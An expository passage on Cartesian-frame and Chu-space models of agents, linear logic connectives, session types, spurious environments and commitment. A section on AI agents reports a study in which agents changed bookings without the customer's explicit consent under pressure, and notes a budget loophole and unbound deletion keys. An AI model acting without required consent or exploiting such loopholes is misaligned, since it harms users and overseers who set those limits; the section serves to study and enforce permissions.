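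A frame forgets more. Take Blass's nested formula and let each of its eight letters be a frame with one option, one environment and its own outcome. The formulas for sum and product give the size of the whole table:

| | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| A & B | 1 | 2 |
| (A & B) ⊕ (C & D) | 2 | 4 |
| the whole formula | 4 | 8 |

Each row is a complete plan for the server, and each column is one for the client. The server has four rows because it needs an answer for each bracket the client might pick, and each answer can go two ways. The client has eight columns because it picks one of two brackets and needs a reply to each of the server's two possible answers. The table gives the outcome for each pair of plans, as if both sides had handed them to a referee, so the three turns appear only in the labels.

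Any game yields a table in this way, since a strategy for Player and a strategy for Opponent determine a single play. But the table doesn't determine the game. Suppose the driver with three roads first rules out the country road and later picks one of the other two. The game has a position in which she has given up one road but not yet chosen between the remaining two, but its frame has the same three rows as a single choice among three roads. To describe the intermediate position, we need another frame, the committed one. Abramsky and Jagadeesan accordingly find only rudimentary game content in Lafont and Streicher's tables, which are the same objects as frames.

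### Protocols as formulas

The idea that a connective determines who acts next has a practical use in computer science. A session type describes which messages two programs may exchange on a channel, and in what order. Kohei Honda, who introduced session types in 1993, already used ⊕ for selecting an option and & for offering a choice, but his notation for sending and receiving had no evident link to the logic. Luís Caires and Frank Pfenning supplied the link in 2010. *Linear Logic Propositions as Session Types*, by Caires, Pfenning and Toninho, gives the full account. Wadler's *Propositions as sessions* (2014) gives a version for classical linear logic, which treats the two ends of a channel symmetrically.

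| Type of the channel | What the program does |
|---|---|
| A ⊗ B | sends an A, then continues as B |
| A ⅋ B | receives an A, then continues as B |
| A ⊕ B | selects A or B and continues with it |
| A & B | offers both and continues with the one the other side selects |
| 1 | sends a signal that ends the session |
| ⊥ | receives that signal |

Wadler, like many readers of Girard's original paper, had some difficulty finding an intuitive meaning for ⅋. Here it means receiving. The copycat corresponds to a program that forwards every message between two channels, in both directions.

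Two programs may share a channel only if its types at the two ends are dual, meaning that wherever one program sends, the other must be ready to receive, and wherever one selects, the other must offer. A type checker enforces this before the code runs, using the rules of linear logic. It accepts a program as type A & B only if the program has a branch for A and a branch for B. A program of type A ⊕ B selects one of them and must then behave as that type requires.

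The type of a channel changes as the conversation goes on. After a program selects A, its end of the channel has type A, and any later step that belongs only to B is an error. At the other end, the branch for B disappears. A program that would go back on its selection fails the type check, so whether to keep to a selection is never decided at run time.

Caires and colleagues prove that a program that passes the check still passes after each step of communication. They also prove progress, meaning that a complete system of checked programs never gets stuck halfway through a session. Progress depends on the logic's rule that two programs can join only along a single channel. If they shared two, each could wait to receive on one channel before sending on the other, and both would wait forever. *A Gentle Overview of Asynchronous Session-based Concurrency* (2024) describes a system with looser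 rules for connecting programs, so programs with matching types can deadlock in this way.

### A protocol for permission

Wadler's main example is a shop where a client selects "buy" or "quote". A request for permission can take a similar form. Suppose a software agent clearing disk space needs an operator's consent to delete a folder. It can ask or quit. If it asks, it sends the folder's name, and the operator grants or denies the request. To grant it, the operator sends a key that the file store accepts in return for deleting a folder. The agent then sends the operator a receipt.

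The agent's end of the channel has the type

(Folder ⊗ ((Key∗ ⅋ (Receipt ⊗ 1)) & ⊥)) ⊕ 1

and the operator's end has the dual type

(Folder∗ ⅋ ((Key ⊗ (Receipt∗ ⅋ ⊥)) ⊕ 1)) & ⊥.

| Step | Agent | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| ask or quit | selects (⊕) | offers both (&) |
| name of the folder | sends (⊗) | receives (⅋) |
| grant or deny | offers both (&) | selects (⊕) |
| key, if granted | receives (⅋) | sends (⊗) |
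| receipt, if granted | sends (⊗) | receives (⅋) |

The agent reaches the file store through another channel, of type ?(Key ⊗ (Receipt∗ ⅋ ⊥)). The agent sends a key on this channel and receives a receipt, and the marker ? lets it do this any number of times, including none. The type checker then constrains the agent's program at each stage.

1. The agent selects "ask". From here on the program must send a folder name. One that asked and then tried to quit would fail the check.
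2. After the name comes &, so the program needs code for both answers. A programmer who forgot to handle a denial would get an error before the agent ever ran.
3. If the operator denies the request, the session ends and the agent holds no key. Only the operator supplies keys, and the store does nothing without one, so no program that deletes the folder on this branch can pass.
4. If the operator grants the request, the agent holds one key. Without contraction it cannot use the key twice, and without weakening it cannot keep the key for later. It has to delete a folder and send the receipt.

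These types don't tie the key to the folder that the agent named, so an agent could ask about one folder and delete another. The progress theorem also assumes a checked program at the operator's end, but a human operator might never answer.

With only one folder to ask about, the exchange makes a small frame:

| | would grant | would deny |
|---|---|---|
| **ask** | folder deleted | request denied |
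| **quit** | nothing happens | nothing happens |

Asking removes the bottom row, and a grant then removes the right-hand column. The agent's move is therefore a commitment, and the operator's answer has the effect of an assumption. A frame reflects what each side knows when it chooses, but not the timing of the choices. The table would be the same if the operator had sealed the answer in an envelope the day before. But if the agent could read the answer before deciding whether to ask, the table would have four rows, because the agent could then make its choice depend on the answer, for example by asking only if it is yes.

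### Session types for AI agents

In practice, permissions are often enforced much less strictly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examines five commercial AI agents and several systems proposed by researchers. At the weak end of its classification, no known mechanism enforces the user's wishes, so compliance depends on the agent's best efforts. Some systems use another AI model to judge whether an action complies, but its answers can vary from one occasion to the next. Others generate enforcement code from the user's policy in advance.

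Session types are checked against programs, and a language model is not a program in the relevant sense. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, concludes that software has to enforce the model's side of a protocol while the model runs. Concordat is a programming library based on session types and on typestate, an older idea in which an object's current state determines which operations are available on it. The programmer declares the states of a conversation and the tools allowed in each. At every turn the model receives only the allowed tools, and the library rejects any other call before it has an effect. In the library's refund example, the model has to verify the customer's identity before it can propose a refund. It can ask for approval, but only a human can grant it, much as ⊕ belongs to the operator in the permission protocol.

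Sikaroudi tested the idea on 50 simulated airline tasks in which an agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. The simulated customers pushed back when the agent first asked, with replies such as "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent had the rule only in its instructions. When it ran on gpt-4.1, it changed bookings without consent in 13 of the 50 tasks, and when it ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, it did so in 29 out of 128 runs. The Concordat agent never did. With gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent completed 22 tasks and the ordinary agent completed 20. With Haiku, they completed 105 and 112 runs respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. When customers cooperated, the ordinary agent did not break the rule either.

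The zero is less informative than it looks, as Sikaroudi acknowledges, because the library and the evaluation used the same test for consent. Any customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" unlocked the tools, even "yes, but not that one". How often the ordinary agent broke the rule, and how rarely the usual scoring detected it, is more telling. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the booking ended up as it should. A score based on outcomes doesn't show whether the agent acted before the other side had moved.

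Concordat also treats an agent's budget as a linear resource. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so they can't both spend it. The library enforces this with arithmetic at run time rather than with a type checker. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving one to another agent.

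*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) starts from one global description of a workflow and derives each agent's part from it. Session types for more than two parties do something similar, but they require agents that play no part in a choice to behave consistently whichever way it goes. In the new language, one agent owns each choice and announces the result to the others. Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting systems never deadlock, even when the workflow is generated at run time. The proof concerns the order of messages and treats the language models separately, so it holds regardless of the quality of their output.

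## Do sums and teams contain the right environments?

On Garrabrant's reading, the agent of C ⊕ D can act as either C's agent or D's agent, and the agent of C ⊗ D is the two working as a team. The rows of both tables fit these descriptions, but the columns sometimes don't. Garrabrant pointed this out in the 2020 posts and proposed a repair, which also has drawbacks.

### Alice and her two promises

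In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice. The entries here are Alice's utilities:

| Alice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 |

If Alice commits to cooperating, only the top row remains. If she commits to defecting, only the bottom row remains. The uncommitted Alice can act as either of these agents, so we might expect the sum of the two committed frames to be her original table. But ⊕ pairs every environment of one frame with every environment of the other, which gives four columns:

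| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the last two columns Bob's move depends on Alice's, which he can't see. Garrabrant calls such columns spurious environments.

They make no difference to what Alice can guarantee, because each row still contains the same utilities as before. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves more generally that a sum can ensure exactly what at least one of its parts can ensure, unless one part has neither rows nor columns. However, a sum can control something that neither part controls. One committed Alice can only ensure that she cooperates and the other can only prevent it, but the agent of the sum can do both, so it controls whether she cooperates. The post at first claimed that a sum controls only what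 its parts control, but Garrabrant deleted the claim after a commenter, Ramana Kumar, found a counterexample of this kind.

The spurious columns affect the comparison between Alice's options. In the original table, defecting earns her 1 more than cooperating whatever Bob does, which is the usual argument for defecting. That argument fails for the table that ⊕ produces, because in the column where Bob copies her, cooperating earns her 2 and defecting earns her 1. The two tables also differ in strength, since there is a morphism from the sum to Alice's original frame but none in the other direction, because no column of the original has a 2 above a 1.

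The same thing happens when the environment is only the weather. Using the two-row umbrella table, we can add the frame of a person who has committed to always carrying an umbrella to the frame of one who has committed to never carrying one. The sum has four columns, and in one of them it rains only if the person leaves the umbrella at home.

This problem doesn't arise for the supervisor who could steer either of two robots, because the location of the ore and the hardness of the rock are separate facts, so every pairing of the two can occur. Rohin Shah gives the example of Alice, who can cook or eat out, and splits her into one subagent that picks a recipe and another that picks a restaurant. The plain sum recombines them correctly if they face separate facts, such as what is in the fridge and which restaurants are open. But if a late train would spoil either plan, the sum wrongly includes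 a column in which the train is late only if she cooks.

### Two players who can destroy the Earth

With teams, a spurious column can remove a guarantee. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a button that destroys the Earth. We write 1 if the Earth survives and 0 if it doesn't. Both players have the same table:

| | other player presses | other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | 0 | 0 |
| **do not press** | 0 | 1 |

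Neither player can ensure survival alone, but together they can by not pressing either button, so the team's table should have a single column. The columns of the tensor are the pairs of functions (g, h) for which the two tables agree.

1. If Alice presses, her table gives 0 whatever happens. So g must send her "press" to a column of Bob's table that contains only zeros, and the only such column is "other player presses". For the same reason, h must send Bob's "press" to that column in Alice's table.
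2. If neither presses, the two tables still have to agree. Either g and h both send "do not press" to "other player does not", which gives 1, or they both send it to "other player presses", which gives 0.

There are therefore two columns:

| Alice and Bob | intended column | column added by ⊗ |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | 0 | 0 |
| **only Alice presses** | 0 | 0 |
| **only Bob presses** | 0 | 0 |
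| **neither presses** | 1 | 0 |

In the added column, the Earth is lost even though neither of them pressed.

We can use promise frames to check what each version of the team guarantees. Garrabrant shows that an agent ensures S exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to its frame. For survival, S is {1}. A morphism from 1_S to the intended team exists and picks "neither presses", but there is none to the tensor, because each of its rows contains a 0.

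So the intended team controls whether the Earth survives, while the team that ⊗ produces can ensure only that the Earth is destroyed. Merging the three identical rows of the tensor gives the table of a single player, so under ⊗ the two players together can guarantee only what either could guarantee alone.

### Deleting columns, but not too many

Garrabrant repairs this by deleting columns, as long as we can still recover both original agents from what is left. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆).

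- A **sub-sum** of C and D is a frame (A ⊔ B, X), where X is a set of columns of C ⊕ D such that C ≃ (A, X) and D ≃ (B, X).
- A **sub-tensor** of C and D is a frame (A × B, X), where X is a set of columns of C ⊗ D such that C ≃ (A, B × X) and D ≃ (B, A × X).

The entries are the same as in C ⊕ D or C ⊗ D. In a sub-sum, keeping only C's rows must give C, and keeping only D's rows must give D, up to duplicates. In a sub-tensor, moving Bob's choice from the team into the environment must give Alice's frame, and moving Alice's choice must give Bob's. Garrabrant writes C ⊞ D for the set of all sub-sums and C ⊠ D for the set of all sub-tensors.

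In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition is that the top row must still contain both a 2 and a 0, and the bottom row both a 3 and a 1. Of the 16 possible sets of columns, seven meet it:

- all four columns
- any three of the four, which can be done in four ways
- "Bob cooperates" and "Bob defects"
- "Bob copies Alice" and "Bob does the opposite"

The third item is the original dilemma. The last is a quite different game, in which Bob always reacts to Alice's move and only the way he reacts varies. Defecting is better for Alice in every column in only two of the seven games: the original dilemma, and the same game with "Bob does the opposite" added.

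The two buttons have two sub-tensors, the intended team and the full tensor. The other sets of columns are the empty set and the added column alone. Neither contains a 1, so we couldn't recover either player's table from them.

### Putting a committed agent back together

We can always rebuild an agent from a commitment and its opposite by using sub-sums. Let C be any frame with options A and environments E, and let B be the options the agent might commit to. The opposite commitment is to choose an option outside B.

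1. The sum of the two committed frames has all the rows of A and a column for every pair (e, f) of environments. A row in B looks up its entry in e, and a row outside B looks up its entry in f.
2. Keep only the columns of the form (e, e). Every row now looks up its entry in the same environment, so the table is C again.
3. The rows in B by themselves form the first committed frame, and the other rows form the second, so this table is a sub-sum.

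In the prisoner's dilemma, the second step keeps the two columns in which Bob's move doesn't depend on Alice's.

In the 2020 posts, C is an additive subagent of D if D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and some other frame, which is where the name comes from. If Garrabrant had used the plain sum, ⊕, instead, Alice's promise to cooperate would not have counted as a commitment. A frame that gave the original Alice when added to the cooperating Alice would need a row with both a 3 and a 1. But ⊕ pairs every column of that frame with every column of the cooperating Alice's, so the sum would have a column with a 2 and a 1, and the original table has no such column.

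Similarly, when externalizing splits an agent into a team of two players, the original agent is always equivalent to a sub-tensor of the players' frames.

### What the repair costs

A connective of linear logic takes two formulas and gives one, but ⊞ and ⊠ take two frames and give a set of frames, so they are not connectives in this sense. The frames in the set can also differ in important ways. For example, the team of button players can save the Earth in one of its two sub-tensors but not in the other. The players' tables aren't enough to determine which is right, so the modeller needs more information about the situation.

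Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the whole situation first. In their definitions of both kinds of subagent, the smaller and larger tables come from a single function. In the button example, this function gives the outcome for each combination of Alice's action, Bob's action and the state of everything else. If nobody else has a button, "everything else" has one possible state, so the team's table has one column. This method never produces a spurious environment, but the modeller must know the team's environment at the start, whereas the appeal of ⊗ was that the modeller could derive it from the members' frames.

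Some results that depend on the plain operations also fail for the repaired ones, including the formula for assuming, Assume^S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊗ C. For the driver with three roads and S = {5, 6, 7}, the tensor correctly deletes the rainy column. A sub-tensor takes all its columns from the tensor, so it can't include rain either. But a sub-tensor must let us recover the driver's own frame, which includes rain, so the promise frame 1_S and the driver's frame have no sub-tensor.

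The formula for commitment, Commit^S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊸ C, has the same limitation, because 1_S ⊸ C is the dual of 1_S ⊗ C∗. If the commitment rules out any row of C, then 1_S and C∗ have no sub-tensor. We therefore need the plain tensor to write a commitment as an implication, and a sub-sum to recombine the committed agent with its opposite.

### Forgetting who voted

In the three-way vote on a party, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames had exactly the right two columns because the worlds recorded every vote. Suppose they record only whether the party takes place, and that a majority decides. Some of Jack's four columns then become identical, which leaves three:

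| Jack | no party either way | Jack's vote decides | party either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **for** | no | yes | yes |
| **against** | no | no | yes |

Kate's table is the same. There are now two ways to find the table for Jack and Kate's team. One is to take the tensor of the detailed tables, as before, and only then replace each list of voters with the result. The two rows in which Jack and Kate disagree become identical, so we can merge them:

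| Jack and Kate | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| **both for** | yes | yes |
| **one for, one against** | no | yes |
| **both against** | no | no |

Two people out of three are a majority, so the team controls whether there is a party.

The other way is to replace the votes with results first and then take the tensor of the smaller tables. Each column of this tensor is a rule that turns Jack's and Kate's votes into a result. If we hold Kate's vote fixed, the results for Jack's two votes must match one of the three columns in his table. No column has "no" when he votes for the party and "yes" when he votes against it, so a vote for the party can never be what stops it. The same goes for Kate's vote. Exactly six rules satisfy these conditions:

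| Jack and Kate | never | if both want it | as Kate votes | as Jack votes | if either wants it | always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **both for** | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **only Jack for** | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **only Kate for** | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **both against** | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The intended columns are "if both want it", which is what happens when Luke votes against, and "if either wants it", which is what happens when he votes for. The other four are spurious. Although Jack and Kate are a majority, they can no longer ensure a party, because of "never", or prevent one, because of "always".

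Sub-tensors don't narrow this down much. Of the 64 sets we could choose from these six columns, 40 let us recover both Jack's table and Kate's, and one of those 40 is the intended pair.

More detailed worlds also solve the problem in the button example. Shah discusses a similar game and notes that if the worlds record who pressed, the players' frames determine the team's frame uniquely. Neither table then contains a world in which the Earth is lost even though nobody pressed, so the tensor can't include one.

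Describing worlds in more detail doesn't remove the spurious columns from sums. Replacing detailed worlds with coarser ones before taking the sum gives the same result as doing so afterwards. The umbrella table already records both the weather and what the person carries, and the sum of its two halves still has spurious columns.

### When the extra columns belong

Whether a column is spurious depends on the situation we had in mind. Shah points out that Alice's and Bob's tables don't rule out a third person, Charlie, who might also press. If Charlie exists, the tensor is correct, and its added column is the one in which he presses. The tensor's collapse to a single player's table also makes sense, because Alice and Bob now act as one player against Charlie.

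Garrabrant describes a voting rule for which all six columns are right. After the vote, somebody flips a coin. If it lands heads, the majority decides, and if it lands tails, one of the three voters decides alone.

| Column | How it can come about |
|---|---|
| never | Luke decides alone and votes against |
| if both want it | the majority decides and Luke votes against |
| as Kate votes | Kate decides alone |
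| as Jack votes | Jack decides alone |
| if either wants it | the majority decides and Luke votes for |
| always | Luke decides alone and votes for |

Once we merge identical columns, Jack's and Kate's tables are each the same under this rule as under simple majority voting. The two tables don't determine which rule is in force, so an operation that takes only the tables as input has to allow for both rules.

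The plain sum is right for the prisoner's dilemma if Bob can see Alice's move before he chooses his own. Garrabrant's definition of observation makes this precise. An agent observes a set of worlds S if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that gives the same result as the first when the world is in S and the same result as the second when it isn't. The person who can look out of the window observes rain, because "umbrella only if it rains" is one of their options.

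Garrabrant proves that an agent observes S exactly when its frame is equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁, where every outcome of C₀ is in S and every outcome of C₁ is outside it. To apply this to Bob, we take S to be {0, 2}, the outcomes in which Alice cooperates, and transpose Alice's table so that Bob becomes the agent. Transposing turns a product into a sum, so Bob observes whether Alice cooperates exactly when her table is equivalent to the plain sum of its two committed versions. So ⊕ combines two commitments correctly when the other player can see which one the agent has chosen, but the original dilemma assumes that the other player can't see this.

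The plain operations are cautious, even where some of their extra columns are spurious. Every sub-sum and sub-tensor has the same rows as the plain version and no additional columns. So if a team can ensure something in the plain tensor, it can also ensure it in every sub-tensor, and we can rely on the guarantee without knowing who else is involved. The lack of a guarantee in the plain tensor is much weaker evidence about what the team can't ensure. Alice and Bob can't ensure survival in the plain tensor for the two buttons, but they can in fact ensure it if no one else has a button. Underestimating a team in this way is fairly safe for someone who depends on it, but not for someone who needs an upper limit on what its members could do together.

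## Does the matrix model treat anything as scarce?

On the resource reading, a proof is a transaction that uses up its assumptions. Morphisms interpret proofs, but morphisms between particular frames don't track what is used up. An agent can add a teammate without using anything up, and it usually can't get rid of one.

### A teammate for nothing

Let D = (B, F, ⋆) be any frame whose agent has at least one option. The unit 1 has a single option, p, which leads to world w in environment w. Each row b of D gives a morphism from 1 to D that sends p to b and each environment f of D back to the world b⋆f. This is a morphism because p in environment b⋆f and b in environment f both lead to the world b⋆f.

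Now let C = (A, E, ·) be any other frame. There is also a morphism from C to C ⊗ D:

1. Send each option a of C forward to the pair (a, b), so that the teammate always does b.
2. A column of C ⊗ D is a pair of functions (g, h), where h(b) is the environment that C's agent faces if its teammate does b. Send the column back to h(b).
3. The lookups agree, because ⊗ defines the entry for (a, b) in this column as a·h(b).

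In resource terms, the first morphism means that D can be obtained without using anything up, and the second means that anyone who has C can have D as well. Neither is a law of linear logic, and the second isn't a law of ordinary logic either, since A does not imply "A and B".

The restaurant example shows how the two kinds of accounting differ. Let "spaghetti" again be the one-by-one frame whose entry is spaghetti, and let "dollar" be the corresponding frame for a dollar. Suppose a plate of spaghetti costs a dollar.

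| | Linear logic | Morphism between the frames |
|---|---|---|
| from nothing to spaghetti | no | yes |
| from a dollar to spaghetti | yes | no |
| from one plate of spaghetti to two | no | yes |
| from spaghetti to nothing | no | no |

There is no morphism from "dollar" to "spaghetti" because the two lookups would give different worlds. One plate of spaghetti yields two because spaghetti ⊗ spaghetti is also a table whose only entry is spaghetti.

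We can't make the spaghetti scarce by giving its frame no options. In a table without rows, all columns are identical, so merging them leaves at most one. If one is left, the frame is the unit 0, from which anything follows.

An option in a frame is something the agent can already do, and the matrix doesn't record what it uses up. A frame can describe an agent with limited resources, but only by leaving out rows. If the agent has one dollar, the matrix might have a row for buying a coffee and a row for buying a bun, but no row for buying both.

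### Why discarding fails

A morphism from C to 1 would let us discard C. It must send every option of C to p and each world w back to some environment h(w) of C. The lookups agree only if a·h(w) = w for every option a, so for every world w, C needs an environment that produces w whatever the agent does.

Few of the frames in the earlier examples meet this condition. "Spaghetti" fails it because it has no column for any other outcome. Jack's detailed voting frame fails it because nobody else can settle how Jack votes. More generally, if an agent can ensure a set of worlds other than the set of all worlds, its frame has no morphism to 1.

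Discarding fails in linear logic because every assumption must be used, but it fails in frames because a morphism from C to 1 would mean that the agent of 1, which has no power, is at least as well placed as C's agent. That can't be true if C's agent can guarantee something.

### An agent teamed with itself

Since C always has a morphism to C ⊗ D, we can take D to be C, which gives a morphism from C to C ⊗ C if C has an option. Garrabrant proved that if C's agent controls anything, C ⊗ C is equivalent to ⊤, the frame with one option and no environments, so in that case the morphism is not a way of turning one dollar into two.

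This is the extreme case of team members who overlap. In one row of the team of Jack and Jack, he votes both for and against the party. No world fits that row, so the table has no columns. Jack's frame has a morphism to this team, but it is worthless because every frame has a morphism to ⊤.

Tensoring a table with itself can produce an agent that controls nothing. If we tensor the four-row umbrella table, including the extra column for a meteor strike, with itself, the result has exactly one column. Every entry in that column is the meteor strike, because only then can one copy carry an umbrella while the other leaves it at home.

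If options were resources, a second copy of an agent would be worth having, just as a second dollar is. In frames, a second copy is inconsistent rather than hard to get. To model two people with a dollar each, we need two different frames, along with worlds that record both purchases, as the worlds in the voting example record each person's vote.

We can copy promise frames freely, since 1_S ⊗ 1_S ≅ 1_S, but we can't discard them unless S contains every world. A commitment in this model is therefore a standing constraint, which the agent doesn't use up by keeping it. If a driver has promised to stay within S and does so on Monday, the promise still binds her on Tuesday.

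### Maps that work for every frame

A defender of the resource reading can reply that we should look for scarcity in proofs rather than in individual morphisms. Linear logic allows a morphism from one particular frame C to C ⊗ C, but it rules out a proof of A ⊸ A ⊗ A, which would give a family of such morphisms, one for every frame that A could stand for, all constructed in the same way. The free teammate doesn't give such a family, because somebody has to choose the option b, and no general rule picks an option from every frame.

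The mining robot, which has ore in only one of its two shafts, shows what goes wrong. It can neither ensure ore nor prevent it, so the tensor of its frame with itself has columns:

| | ore if they dig in the same shaft | ore if they dig in different shafts |
|---|---|---|
| **both in 1** | ore | nothing |
| **first in 1, second in 2** | nothing | ore |
| **first in 2, second in 1** | nothing | ore |
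| **both in 2** | ore | nothing |

The obvious way to copy the robot is to send "shaft 1" to "both in 1" and "shaft 2" to "both in 2". This isn't a morphism, because both of these rows contain ore in the first column, but the robot's own table has no column with ore in both shafts.

Fixing the second robot in shaft 1 does give a morphism, but so does fixing it in shaft 2, and nothing in the table favours either. If we swap the names of the shafts, the robot's table stays the same but the first morphism turns into the second. No morphism from this frame to its tensor with itself survives the swap:

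1. Any such morphism has to send one shaft to a row where the robots dig in the same shaft, and the other to a row where they dig in different shafts. Otherwise it would produce a column with two equal entries, and the robot's table has none.
2. Swapping the names turns a "same shaft" row into another "same shaft" row. A morphism that survives the swap would therefore send both shafts to "same" rows or both to "different" rows.

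So no uniform rule can copy the robot, which agrees with linear logic.

*Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces* makes "constructed in the same way" precise. It relates two frames, C and D, by matching some of C's options with some of D's, and some of C's environments with some of D's. An option may have several partners or none. The only condition is that if option a matches option b, and environment e matches environment f, then a·e and b⋆f are the same outcome. Swapping the shafts matches the mining frame with itself in this way.

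A matching between frames extends to compound frames. For example, (a, a′) in C ⊗ C matches (b, b′) in D ⊗ D if a matches b and a′ matches b′. A family of morphisms is a **logical transformation** if it always sends matching options forward to matching options and matching environments back to matching environments.

Devarajan and colleagues prove that logical transformations correspond one to one with proofs, if we ignore detours and differences in how a proof is written down. The theorem covers formulas built from letters with ⊗, ⅋ and negation, and frames with two possible outcomes. For example, (A ⊗ A) ⊸ (A ⊗ A) has two proofs, one that leaves the A's in place and one that swaps them, and exactly two logical transformations.

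In frames, the number of times a letter occurs does matter. In such a proof, each occurrence of a letter is linked to one other occurrence of the same letter with the opposite sign. A ⊸ A ⊗ A has one A as input and two as output, so one output A has no partner and the formula has no such proof.

The proof of the theorem also shows why a uniform map can't ignore an input. It uses a frame with the same form as the earlier one where a deal goes through only if both sides accept. Suppose a family of morphisms turns several inputs into one output, and every letter stands for this frame.

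1. In the tensor of several such frames, the row where everyone accepts is the only one that contains a "deal". If anyone refuses, the whole row reads "no deal".
2. By the equation for morphisms, a row that reads "no deal" throughout can only go to another such row. So if any input is "refuse", the output is "refuse".
3. A logical transformation has to send the row where everyone accepts to "accept".

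Changing any single input from "accept" to "refuse" therefore changes the output. A map that kept the first input and discarded the second would break the rule in step 2, because it would send (accept, refuse) to "accept". The argument also excludes the mix rule, which Abramsky and Jagadeesan had to add to make the logic fit their games.

The reply is correct, but the theorem does not cover the units, the additives & and ⊕, or the exponentials. De Paiva and Pratt say that Dominic Hughes and Rob van Glabbeek supplied the missing account of proofs with additives in 2003.

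Frames satisfy some laws about the units that linear logic doesn't prove. One is 1 ⅋ 1 ⊢ 1, which Lafont and Streicher had noticed and Pratt (1996) mentions in the mailing-list discussion *defining sets from abelian groups*. Its dual is ⊥ ⊢ ⊥ ⊗ ⊥. The agent of ⊥ decides everything, so when there are at least two worlds, ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ has no environments, like the team of Jack and Jack. The dual law contains no letters, so it still holds if we require the same construction for every frame.

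The theorem also concerns what holds for all agents, whereas a commitment belongs to a particular agent. When the driver gives up the country road, her loss depends on the entries in her own table, and a formula made only of letters and connectives can't refer to them. So we can't infer from the theorem that she has used anything up.

### What a reusable agent would be

Lafont and Streicher also used frames to interpret !, the marker for reusable assumptions. A frame that interprets !A has to allow both discarding and copying, for which the general term is a comonoid, as Melliès, Tabareau and Tasson (2010), in *An explicit formula for the free exponential modality of linear logic*, explain. For tables with two outcomes, Pratt (2018), in *The Duality of Time and Information in Concurrency and Branching Time*, gives two conditions that amount to the following:

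- **Discarding:** for each outcome, the frame has a column that contains only that outcome.
- **Copying:** in every column of C ⊗ C, the entries in the rows (a, a) form a column of C.

The mining robot fails both. Jack's voting frame passes both if the worlds record only whether the party takes place. Its columns are "no party either way", "Jack's vote decides" and "party either way", so each outcome has its own column. The tensor of this frame with itself has the six columns we found earlier for Jack and Kate. In each of them, the entries in the rows "both for" and "both against" are yes and yes, yes and no, or no and no, and each pair is a column of Jack's table. We can therefore copy Jack's vote into both places on the team.

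A frame that fails the conditions can be made reusable by adding columns. The simplest method uses a correspondence described in nLab's *Chu construction*, which turns any set of options into a frame with a column for every possible assignment of outcomes to those options. To form !C, we keep C's options, forget its environments and add all these columns. For the mining robot, with ore and nothing as the only outcomes, this gives:

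| | ore in 1 | ore in 2 | ore in both | ore in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **shaft 1** | ore | nothing | ore | nothing |
| **shaft 2** | nothing | ore | ore | nothing |

The column "ore in both" was missing when we tried to copy the robot. With this definition, !(C & D) ≅ !C ⊗ !D, which is the law Wadler illustrated with two airlines. The frames on both sides of the isomorphism have a row for each pair of options and a column for each assignment of outcomes to those pairs.

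Another version, the free exponential, adds only the columns that discarding and copying require. *Dagger linear logic and categorical quantum mechanics* (2023) states a theorem of Barr's that free exponentials exist for Chu's construction over a broad class of categories, including ordinary sets. The two versions agree for the mining robot. For Jack, the free version adds nothing, while the simple one adds a column in which the party takes place only if he votes against it.

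Jack's frame needs no extra columns because voting for the party never makes it less likely to happen. Without such an ordering, reuse is much more demanding. If there are two outcomes and countably many options, and no option's row has a "yes" everywhere that another's does, a reusable frame must contain every possible column. Pratt dates this result to 1995 and adds that in 2015 Pace Nielsen found a counterexample with uncountably many options.

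Whichever version we use, a reusable agent can ensure only the set of all worlds, because discarding requires each world to have a column that produces it whatever the agent chooses. For any smaller set S, Commit^S would therefore delete all the agent's rows.

Marking a promise with ! also removes its restrictions on the outcome. The frame 1_S has one option and a column for each outcome in S. To make it discardable, we have to add a column for every outcome that the promise excluded, and the result is 1, the promise that excludes nothing. An agent can already rely on a promise as often as it likes, so ! only adds permission to discard it.

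## Can the model explain why giving up options helps?

In frames, an agent that commits itself loses rows, yet people often bind themselves because they expect to gain from it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes bargaining tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Paying more than $16,000 would now leave the buyer worse off than not buying, so a seller who prefers $16,000 to losing the sale has to accept that price.

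Economists already had a related model from 1934, when Heinrich von Stackelberg studied markets in which one firm sets its output first and a rival then responds. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) apply this idea to two-player games in general, with a leader who commits to a strategy and another player who gives the best reply. If the leader can also commit to randomising, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as when both players choose at once.

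### What a frame records

Garrabrant gives the example of a student before a test. If she doesn't study, she gets a C+. If she does, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and how demanding her teacher is. Yesterday she could also have planned to copy another student's answers for a sure A+, but she decided not to cheat. She was stronger yesterday in the sense that there is a morphism from today's frame to yesterday's but none back, because nothing she can do today leads to an A+ in every environment.

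If she now learns that her teacher is demanding, she loses a column instead of a row, which makes her stronger. But there is no morphism in either direction between this better-informed student and yesterday's student, so we can't say which is stronger.

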